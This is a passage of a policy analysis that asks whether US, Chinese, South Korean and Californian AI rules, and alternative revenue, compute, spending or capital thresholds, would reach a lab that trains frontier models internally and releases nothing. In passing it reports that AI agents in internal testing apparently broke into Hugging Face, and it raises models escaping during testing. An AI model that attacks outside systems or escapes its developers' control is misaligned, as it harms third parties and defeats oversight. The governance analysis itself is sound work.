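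The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, explained the link to defence in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It said makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would need to build these models into their products. The government therefore had to know which companies were developing them, whether the models were reliable, and how well the companies protected them from attack. BIS also wanted safety test results so that the defence industry could prepare for enemies using similar models.

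Section 705 covers studies of what industry *could* supply, and a powerful model that nobody can buy yet is an obvious subject for such a study. The example lab would therefore have had a weak objection if it argued that it supplies nothing to the armed forces or anyone else. It could have argued more strongly that a power to study industry doesn't extend to permanent safety reporting by every developer above a threshold. No court appears to have decided that question.

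### The quarterly reporting rule

BIS first collected the information through a mandatory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS could survey only companies it already knew about, so a lab that had published nothing might never have received the survey.

The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have required anyone conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, to report this to BIS by email every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions on the order's three subjects and on anything else relevant to safety or national security, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

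In the earlier timetable, the example lab decides on its run on 1 March, starts training on 1 April and trains for 100 days. Its first notice would have been due on 15 April, two weeks into the run. If BIS had sent its questions the same day, the answers would have been due by 15 May, about five days before the model passed 10^26 operations. If the lab had instead decided in early January, its notice would have been due on 15 January, eleven weeks before training began.

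This duty is much firmer than the early notice in the EU AI Act, which probably depends on whether the developer means to supply the model in Europe. A lab can't easily claim to be undecided about training a model, because it must secure chips, electricity and contracts months before a run of this size.

The proposed rule would also have been hard to avoid. It defined a company to include non-profits, universities and "any other organized group of persons", so a lab could not have exempted itself by calling its work research. It covered every organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A lab that stopped training would have had to keep confirming this for seven more quarters.

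BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated that their paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The reports would have been confidential unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. A lab worried about its research secrets would still have had to trust the government to keep them secure on its computers, and BIS asked for comments on how to store the reports.

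Comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's June 2026 order created only a voluntary scheme. But the Defense Production Act doesn't depend on either order, so a president could restore the reporting duty without waiting for any of the 2026 federal bills, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

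While the order was in force, it would have covered the example lab as soon as the lab planned its run. The compute trigger would have taken up a few hundred hours of the lab's time a year, but it only required the lab to report, so the lab could have run no safety tests and truthfully told the government that it had no results.

### China's rules for public services

In July 2023 seven Chinese agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA's English translation, 2023). Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The article excludes companies, universities and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering such services to that public.

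The word "use" makes clear that the Measures don't cover a model used only inside the lab, which is still an open question in Europe. A lab in Shanghai could train a model of any size, and its staff could use it every day, without coming under the Measures. Unlike the EU's Recital 97, the Measures make no exception to this for the most capable models.

This fits the agencies' concerns. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their services from generating content that incites subversion or separatism. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and an official filing about their algorithms. A model that only 60 employees can use poses little threat to public opinion. The agencies also wanted to encourage the technology, and the law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text more tolerant of development than the agencies' draft from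 that April.

If the Shanghai lab then opened a chatbot to the Chinese public, its duties would cover how it had trained the model. A provider must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. Inspectors could ask where the training data came from and how the lab had labelled it. The lab would therefore have good reason to keep records from the start, as would a lab that might one day sell in Europe.

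Less public forms of access are harder to classify. The Measures cover services supplied through an API, but only if they are offered to the public. A private trial at one bank probably doesn't qualify, at least while only the bank's analysts use the model. If the bank built the model into an app for its customers, the public would be using it. A lab that served only users outside China would not be covered, even if all its staff and computers were in Shanghai.

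If the Californian lab accepted Chinese users, its main risk would be losing access to them, because the Chinese authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. They can also order a provider to suspend its service, but this would not affect a lab that offers no service.

### Chinese rules since 2023

The best-known Chinese AI rules outside the Interim Measures also deal mainly with what people see online. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and measures on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025. A group of scholars drafted a general AI law in 2024, but Park considers its adoption improbable. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks, but it states a policy for the government and sets no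 threshold at which a lab must act.

Research ethics rules are more likely to affect a Chinese lab before release. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, an organisation whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas must set up a committee to review it. Outside experts must review some projects again, including the development of models that can sway public opinion. These rules apply whether or not the organisation offers a service, so the Shanghai lab might need an ethics review even though the Interim Measures do not cover it. However, the lab would appoint the committee itself, and no amount of training compute would automatically make its work count as sensitive.

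These rules don't appear to add any general duty for a model that only its developer uses, though it is less certain that none of the rules China issued during 2026 apply to internal use. The example lab, which works in California and has no Chinese users, has no duties under the Interim Measures. Regulating only once there is a public service spares researchers a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't cover a model that is stolen or escapes during testing.

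### South Korea's AI business operators

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation under the act's full name, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The act's safety duties use the same compute threshold as California's law, so it may at first seem to cover the example lab.

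Article 32 requires an "AI business operator" to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a system whose training compute reaches a set level. The operator must also have a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and must send the results of these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A government decree sets the compute level at 10^26 operations. According to Park, the decree also limits these duties to systems that use state-of-the-art technology and whose risks could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

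The example lab's model easily clears the compute threshold and would almost certainly meet the other two criteria, but the lab does not fit the definition of an operator. The definition broadly includes "corporations, organizations, individuals, national agencies, etc.", in a translation quoted by CCIA (2025), a technology industry group, but an operator must also be one of two types. A development operator "develops and provides" AI, as Park puts it, and a use operator provides products or services using AI that a development operator has provided. Developing a model without providing it to anyone does not make a lab either type.

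The ministry's guidance supports the same conclusion. It says that a company isn't a use operator if it only uses AI internally to develop what its own business needs, or if it sells things it made with AI. A lab that sold a drug or a software patch developed with its model would therefore seem to be outside the Korean act, although the same sale raises difficult questions in the EU. Courts don't have to follow the guidance, and Park thinks it misreads the definition of a use operator in other ways. But the requirement that a developer also *provide* its AI is in the act itself.

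The act's reach abroad doesn't change this. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the act applies to AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets inside it. Suppose the example lab's agents broke into a company in Seoul, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The effect in South Korea would be obvious, but the lab wouldn't have provided AI to anyone, so it wouldn't be an operator with duties under Article 32. Other Korean laws, such as those against hacking, would be a better basis for action.

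If the lab let Koreans use a free online chatbot, it would be providing AI, since the definition, as Park gives it, doesn't require payment. But it might not need a representative in South Korea. A foreign operator needs one only if it has at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million) in yearly turnover, 10 billion won (about $6.7 million) in turnover from AI, an average of a million Korean users in the last quarter of the year, or a previous fine under the act. A lab with no revenue, 900,000 Korean users and no previous fine would meet none of these tests.

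### A small product and a large secret model

A lab could also come under the act by selling a model much weaker than its best one. For example, a lab in Seoul might keep a model trained with 2×10^26 operations for its staff and sell a small translation model to the public. Selling the small model makes the lab an AI business operator. Article 32 requires an operator to ensure the safety of "an AI system" above the threshold, and in Park's translation it doesn't say that the operator must be providing that system. Read literally, the article would require the lab to manage the risks of its internal model because it sells the translation model.

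The lab would reply that the act is meant to regulate AI that reaches users, and that its duties shouldn't extend to everything else an operator owns. That argument is fair, but it fits badly with a duty that covers a system's whole life, including the time before anyone outside has used it. The case for coverage is weaker if the large secret model stays in California, because it would also have to affect Korean users or markets to be covered.

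The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would be a minor penalty even for a lab that was covered. The ministry can also order an operator to correct a violation or suspend what it is doing, which could harm a lab far more. In January 2026 the ministry announced a one-year grace period for investigations and fines, except in serious cases such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

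Park and others have criticised the act's thresholds. ITIF, an American think tank, complained of "blunt regulatory triggers" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). Park argues that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, because a model can also gain ability from extra computing power while it is running. This is a good reason to revisit the figure of 10^26, but a lower figure wouldn't bring in the example lab. The main amendments requested by the country's AI strategy council wouldn't either. They concern whom the act protects and how developers, distributors and business users share its duties.

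The AI Basic Act covers a developer only if it also provides AI, so the example lab has no duties under it. This rule avoids burdening companies that only experiment, but a lab in Seoul can train a model far above the safety threshold without having to tell the ministry.

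## Revenue, spending or compute: which test would reach such a lab

California added its revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to spare start-ups. For about a week before that, the bill would have applied all its developer duties to the example lab. Of the alternatives to a revenue test, a compute test reaches such a lab most reliably. A test based on resources, such as spending or capital raised, better identifies the labs that can afford expensive duties.

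### How California came to use revenue

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, regardless of the developer's sales. The cost figure was a late addition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that critics expected a fixed compute threshold to cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper. The bill's text (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*) also sets a $10 million test for fine-tuning, based on average cloud prices, and raises its dollar figures with inflation.

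SB 1047 required a developer to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before training began, according to the digest on LegiPlex. The example lab would have needed both by 1 April, when it started training in the earlier timetable. The bill also prohibited developers from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, so the lab couldn't have avoided the ban by keeping its model in-house.

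In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The expert group he then convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report favoured thresholds that go beyond compute to include a model's capabilities, level of risk and downstream impact, such as its number of commercial users. A threshold based on commercial users would miss a lab without products.

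When state senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded SB 53 on 9 July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he described it as a requirement for "the largest AI companies", but the bill measured size by compute alone. Anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or had started to, was a "large developer". The example lab would have had to publish a safety protocol and its assessments of the risks from internal use. It would also have had to report a theft of its weights even if nobody was hurt.

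On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". This exempted the example lab from the main duties, since it sells nothing. In September the threshold rose to $500 million, which the committee listed among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

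The increase matters to the example lab only if interest counts as revenue, because its $280 million in annual interest would exceed the July threshold but not the September one.

The September amendments also removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure. Large developers instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. So even if the Legislature changed the revenue test and the example lab became a large frontier developer, the public would not see its assessments.

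### The case for revenue

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53's thresholds as a way to cover the largest developers without burdening smaller companies and less capable systems. A compliance team of five people at $300,000 each would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 0.3% of that revenue, but a start-up with a dozen staff and no sales may struggle to pay for one.

Revenue is also fairly easy to audit, because companies already report it to tax authorities. California's climate disclosure laws have revenue thresholds too, and the state's Air Resources Board defined revenue for them using a concept from the tax code. Mondaq's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* explains that officials can check the figure against specific lines of a company's state tax return. SB 53 has no such definition, but the Legislature could add one in a sentence.

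Sales also give a rough idea of how many people depend on a developer's models. A fault in a model with a hundred million users can do damage that the same fault in an unreleased model can't.

### The case against it

Ability to pay is an argument against exempting the example lab, because the same five-person compliance team would cost it $1.5 million a year, about 0.02% of the money it has raised.

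A revenue test doesn't necessarily protect small research groups either. Suppose a group of twelve at a private university trained a model above the compute threshold. The group isn't a separate company, so the university would be the developer. A large research university can take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If that income counts as gross revenue, the group would have all the duties of a large frontier developer, while the example lab, with $7 billion and a much stronger research programme, would have few. In practice, the cost of 10^26 operations is what protects university groups.

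The revenue test is also slow. A lab that started selling in March 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The Air Resources Board's rule would be slower still. According to Mondaq's *CARB Adopts Initial Climate Disclosure Reporting Regulations*, the rule uses the lower of a company's two previous years of revenue, so that one unusual sale doesn't bring a company under the law. In 2028, the lower figure for this lab would be its zero revenue from 2026, so the lab would not become large until January 2029.

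A fixed threshold also creates a cliff. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with $499 million in revenue has few duties and faces no civil penalty, while one with $501 million has the full set of duties and can owe penalties. A company near the threshold could put off the full duties for a year by delaying a large contract from December to January. A spending threshold would create a cliff too, but a lab would have to slow its research to stay below it.

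### Two developers, seven tests

For comparison with the example lab, suppose the university group has a budget of $3 million a year and spends $2 million of it renting chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys a million chip-hours, or about 1.4×10^24 operations if the group uses them all on one model. The table's thresholds for capital and internal use are invented for the comparison, since no bill sets them.

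| Test | Example lab | University group |
|---|---|---|
| Over $500 million in annual revenue | Not met: no sales | Probably met, by the university |
| Over 10^26 operations | Met: 2×10^26 | Not met: 1.4×10^24 |
| Over $100 million to train one model | Met: $280 million | Not met: $2 million |
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Narrowly missed: about $960 million | Not met: $3 million |
| Over $1 billion of capital raised | Met: $7 billion | Not met: none |
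| Dangerous ability found in tests | Unknown until someone tests | Possible, even with a cheap model |
| Over 1 million hours a year of work by its own AI agents | Met: 10.5 million | Not met: 48,000 |

### Compute alone

The July 2025 version of SB 53 used compute alone, and the final version still uses it for its lowest tier. Biden's 2023 order also used compute for its reporting duty. In a working paper, Caputo (2025) explains that compute is appealing because regulators can track the resources that go into a large training run and predict roughly how capable the model will be. They can then concentrate on the companies best able to bear the burden, and impose duties before a dangerous model exists.

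Park, writing about South Korea's law, raises the best objection to a compute test, which is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly used less compute than SB 1047's threshold but outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The threshold can also cover too many models. If the price of computing halved every two years, the university group could afford a run of 10^26 operations in about twelve years, by which time such a model might be unremarkable.

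It can be unclear which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or the part of a run that fails and has to be repeated. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated work and discarded branches of training, because developers could otherwise avoid oversight of much of their work. A lab that used 1.2×10^26 operations, a quarter of them on discarded branches, would be above California's threshold if those counted and below it, at 0.9×10^26, if they didn't.

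A lab that automates its research could also build its strongest model below the compute threshold. Suppose the example lab's model finds a design that needs a tenth as much compute, and the lab uses it to train a stronger successor from scratch with 4×10^25 operations. The lab remains a frontier developer because of the old model, but the new one isn't a frontier model under California's SB 53. The law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, so the lab could lawfully choose not to report an incident with its strongest model.

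These objections are serious, but most of them concern labs close to the compute threshold. They are better reasons to update the threshold and write careful counting rules than to abandon the compute test. The successor problem is harder, and a compute test can't solve it unless it also covers models descended from a frontier model.

### Annual research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could count only spending on compute.

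They compare frontier AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm behaves. Some risks don't come from any one model. A lab can lose a valuable algorithmic secret to a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It can also use a model internally to trade on the financial markets, which is one of their examples. If the example lab made $600 million that way, it might meet California's revenue test even with no customers.

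The proposal suits a lab that never releases anything because its reporting requirements wouldn't depend on a launch. A covered company could have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is "training, storing, or deploying", so nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Because the test includes planned spending, it also avoids the long delay of a revenue test.

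At $1 billion, however, the test could narrowly miss the example lab. Suppose that in one year the lab rents $280 million of computing for its final run and twice as much for experiments and failed attempts, and spends $2 million on each of its 60 staff:

$280 million + $560 million + $120 million = $960 million.

If the lab bought its chips instead, the answer would depend on how their cost was counted. Enough H100s for a 100-day run would cost about $2.6 billion. If the full amount counted in the year the lab paid it, the lab would be far above the threshold that year and perhaps well below it the next. If the cost were spread over five years, it would add $520 million a year, and the total with salaries would be only $640 million. Experiments on the lab's own chips would add little expense beyond electricity. A legislature that wanted to cover such labs would need a lower threshold or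 a clear rule on how to count equipment purchases.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections themselves. The first is that a company could split its spending among several legal entities. They reply that courts have tools for treating connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few frontier developers. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less. Their reply here is weaker, since they accept that other rules would then be necessary and admit they have no very good answer about what those should be.

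They also describe a hybrid that would fit the example lab better. A law could impose company-wide duties on any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, or with more than $100 million of compute. The example lab easily meets both conditions, so its duties would extend to its security, staff and smaller models. The hybrid would keep the drawbacks of measuring compute or training costs, but a lab that discovered a cheaper training method couldn't use it to escape the law.

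### Capital raised

No legislator appears to have proposed a test based on how much money a developer has raised, although it is an obvious way to reach a lab funded by investors. A threshold of $1 billion would cover the example lab and SSI, which have both raised far more. The test would also be unusually easy for outsiders to check, because American companies that sell shares privately usually file a public notice with the securities regulator within 15 days of the first sale.

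The best objection to a fundraising test is that raising money doesn't show that a company is doing anything dangerous. A drug company can raise $1 billion without training a model, so the test would also need a compute threshold. If the law required both, Thinking Machines Lab would probably stay outside it despite raising $2 billion, because its model Inkling used only about 1.1×10^25 operations in its main training run.

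A capital test would also miss labs with other sources of money. A billionaire could lend a lab $5 billion, a chipmaker could provide computers instead of cash, and an established company could pay for research out of profits. A capital test therefore works best as an alternative to a revenue test, so that a frontier developer counts as large if it meets either one. The Legislature would also have to count loans and free computing, or lawyers would soon restructure deals to avoid the test.

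### Dangerous abilities found in tests

A law could instead apply once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, develop a definition based on capabilities and update it as models change. The EU already does something similar by letting the Commission designate smaller models as having systemic risk, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

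This is the only test here that could reach the university group for a good reason. With $50,000 of rented computing, the group could use about 3.6×10^22 operations to adapt an open-weight model to virology. That is less than a thousandth of California's compute threshold, but the adapted model might be more dangerous than a much larger model that writes code.

But someone has to test the model first, and because the example lab gives outsiders no access, its own staff would decide what to look for. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the incentives "quite perverse", because a developer could avoid regulation by not investigating its models. They add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A good law would help officials find out whether a model is dangerous, so it shouldn't apply only after someone has shown that the model is.

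Capability is more useful for adding duties later. A law could require a lab above a compute threshold to test its model, and to adopt stricter security if the results are alarming.

### Extensive internal use

A law could also apply once a developer relied heavily on its own model. New York's 2025 bill came close to this by counting some internal use as deployment. In a related proposal in November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency said developers should disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

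A test based on the hours AI agents work is closest to what worries people about a lab without products. If the example lab's 60 staff each ran 20 agents around the clock all year, the agents would work about 10.5 million hours. If the twelve university researchers each ran two agents for eight hours a day on 250 working days, their agents would work 48,000 hours. A threshold of a million hours would cover the lab and exclude the researchers by a wide margin.

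The number of hours that AI agents work is a poor measure, because a faster agent can do more in each hour. Computing power would be better, though the lab would still have to decide how much of it went to automated research and how much to ordinary experiments, and officials would have to trust its records. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that outsiders struggle to confirm reports on internal use without access to the models and the systems around them, although it argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That argument is more convincing for a company with customers and a reputation to protect than for one that tells the public almost nothing.

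Internal use also begins too late to be the only trigger, because a thief could copy the model as soon as training ended, before staff had started using it.

### What California must recommend by January

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise on whether SB 53's main definitions need changing. They settle which models count as frontier models, who is a frontier developer, and which of those developers are large. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14*, the last definition should apply to "well-resourced" developers, but the department doesn't have to keep revenue as the measure of resources.

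The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consider comments from interested groups and similar thresholds elsewhere. If federal law adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

Revenue does reasonably well on the first two questions, since a developer that starts training in April already knows last year's sales. Outsiders can check the revenue of a listed company, but not usually that of a private lab. A developer can estimate compute before training, but outsiders have to rely on what it discloses. SB 1047 would have helped because, as CSIS notes, it also placed duties on companies that supply computing. Planned spending is also known early, but only to the lab. Capital raised does best on all three questions,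 at least for labs that sell shares. Testing and internal use do worst, because both require access to an existing model.

The criteria point towards keeping compute as the test for the basic duties and adding capital or spending as an alternative to revenue for the heavier ones. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) supports the principle behind using two tests, which is that different AI policies need different criteria for whom they cover. An incident report costs little, so a low threshold is reasonable, while a yearly audit justifies a higher one.

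The department may not go that far. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it considered only comments submitted before 1 June 2026. That was seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The state's list of agency reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the due date for the recommendations but shows none filed. SB 1047 would have let another agency update its definition by regulation, according to the California Legislature's summary, but under SB 53 the Legislature itself would have to enact any change the department recommends.

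In Carnegie's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and co-authors write that deciding which companies the policies should cover is one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years. They also call for a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation could happen inside a lab that has released nothing.

Beyond new definitions, Newsom has asked for state standards that "all AI companies must follow" and for independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Taken literally, "all AI companies" would cover the example lab, the university group if it counts as a company, and every two-person AI start-up. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the standards as applying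 to major developers, in which case the example lab's obligations would depend on how that term is defined. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

### Whether such labs need a law at all

There is a good case for leaving these labs alone. They are few, and SSI is the only well-known company founded with a plan to sell nothing until it builds superintelligence. Officials with technical expertise are scarce and could do more good supervising companies whose models millions of people use. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its limited scope, but also says the state should keep updating its definition of "frontier" as more capable firms enter the market.

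A lab without users also avoids many of the usual dangers. Criminals without access to its model can't trick it into helping them, and no hospital or bank depends on it. Investors will eventually want a return, so most such labs will release something, and the existing laws will then apply. If a model harms someone before that, prosecutors can use hacking laws and the victim can sue. Legislators might also do harm by acting now, because a rule written around one secretive company could burden researchers they hadn't thought of.

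The weakest part of this case is the assumption that a model without users can't hurt outsiders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Hacking laws and lawsuits are of limited use if the victim can't find out whose model was responsible.

Covering these labs would also be a small burden, because there are so few of them. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that quarterly reports on training and safety would take each company about 330 hours a year. That would inconvenience the example lab but would hardly threaten its research. The case for exempting such labs from yearly audits and published frameworks is much stronger, because these would cost more and might expose the research that investors are paying for.

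Waiting for a release is reasonable if the lab releases its model soon after training it, but works badly if the lab spends two years using the model to build successors and then sells only the last of them.
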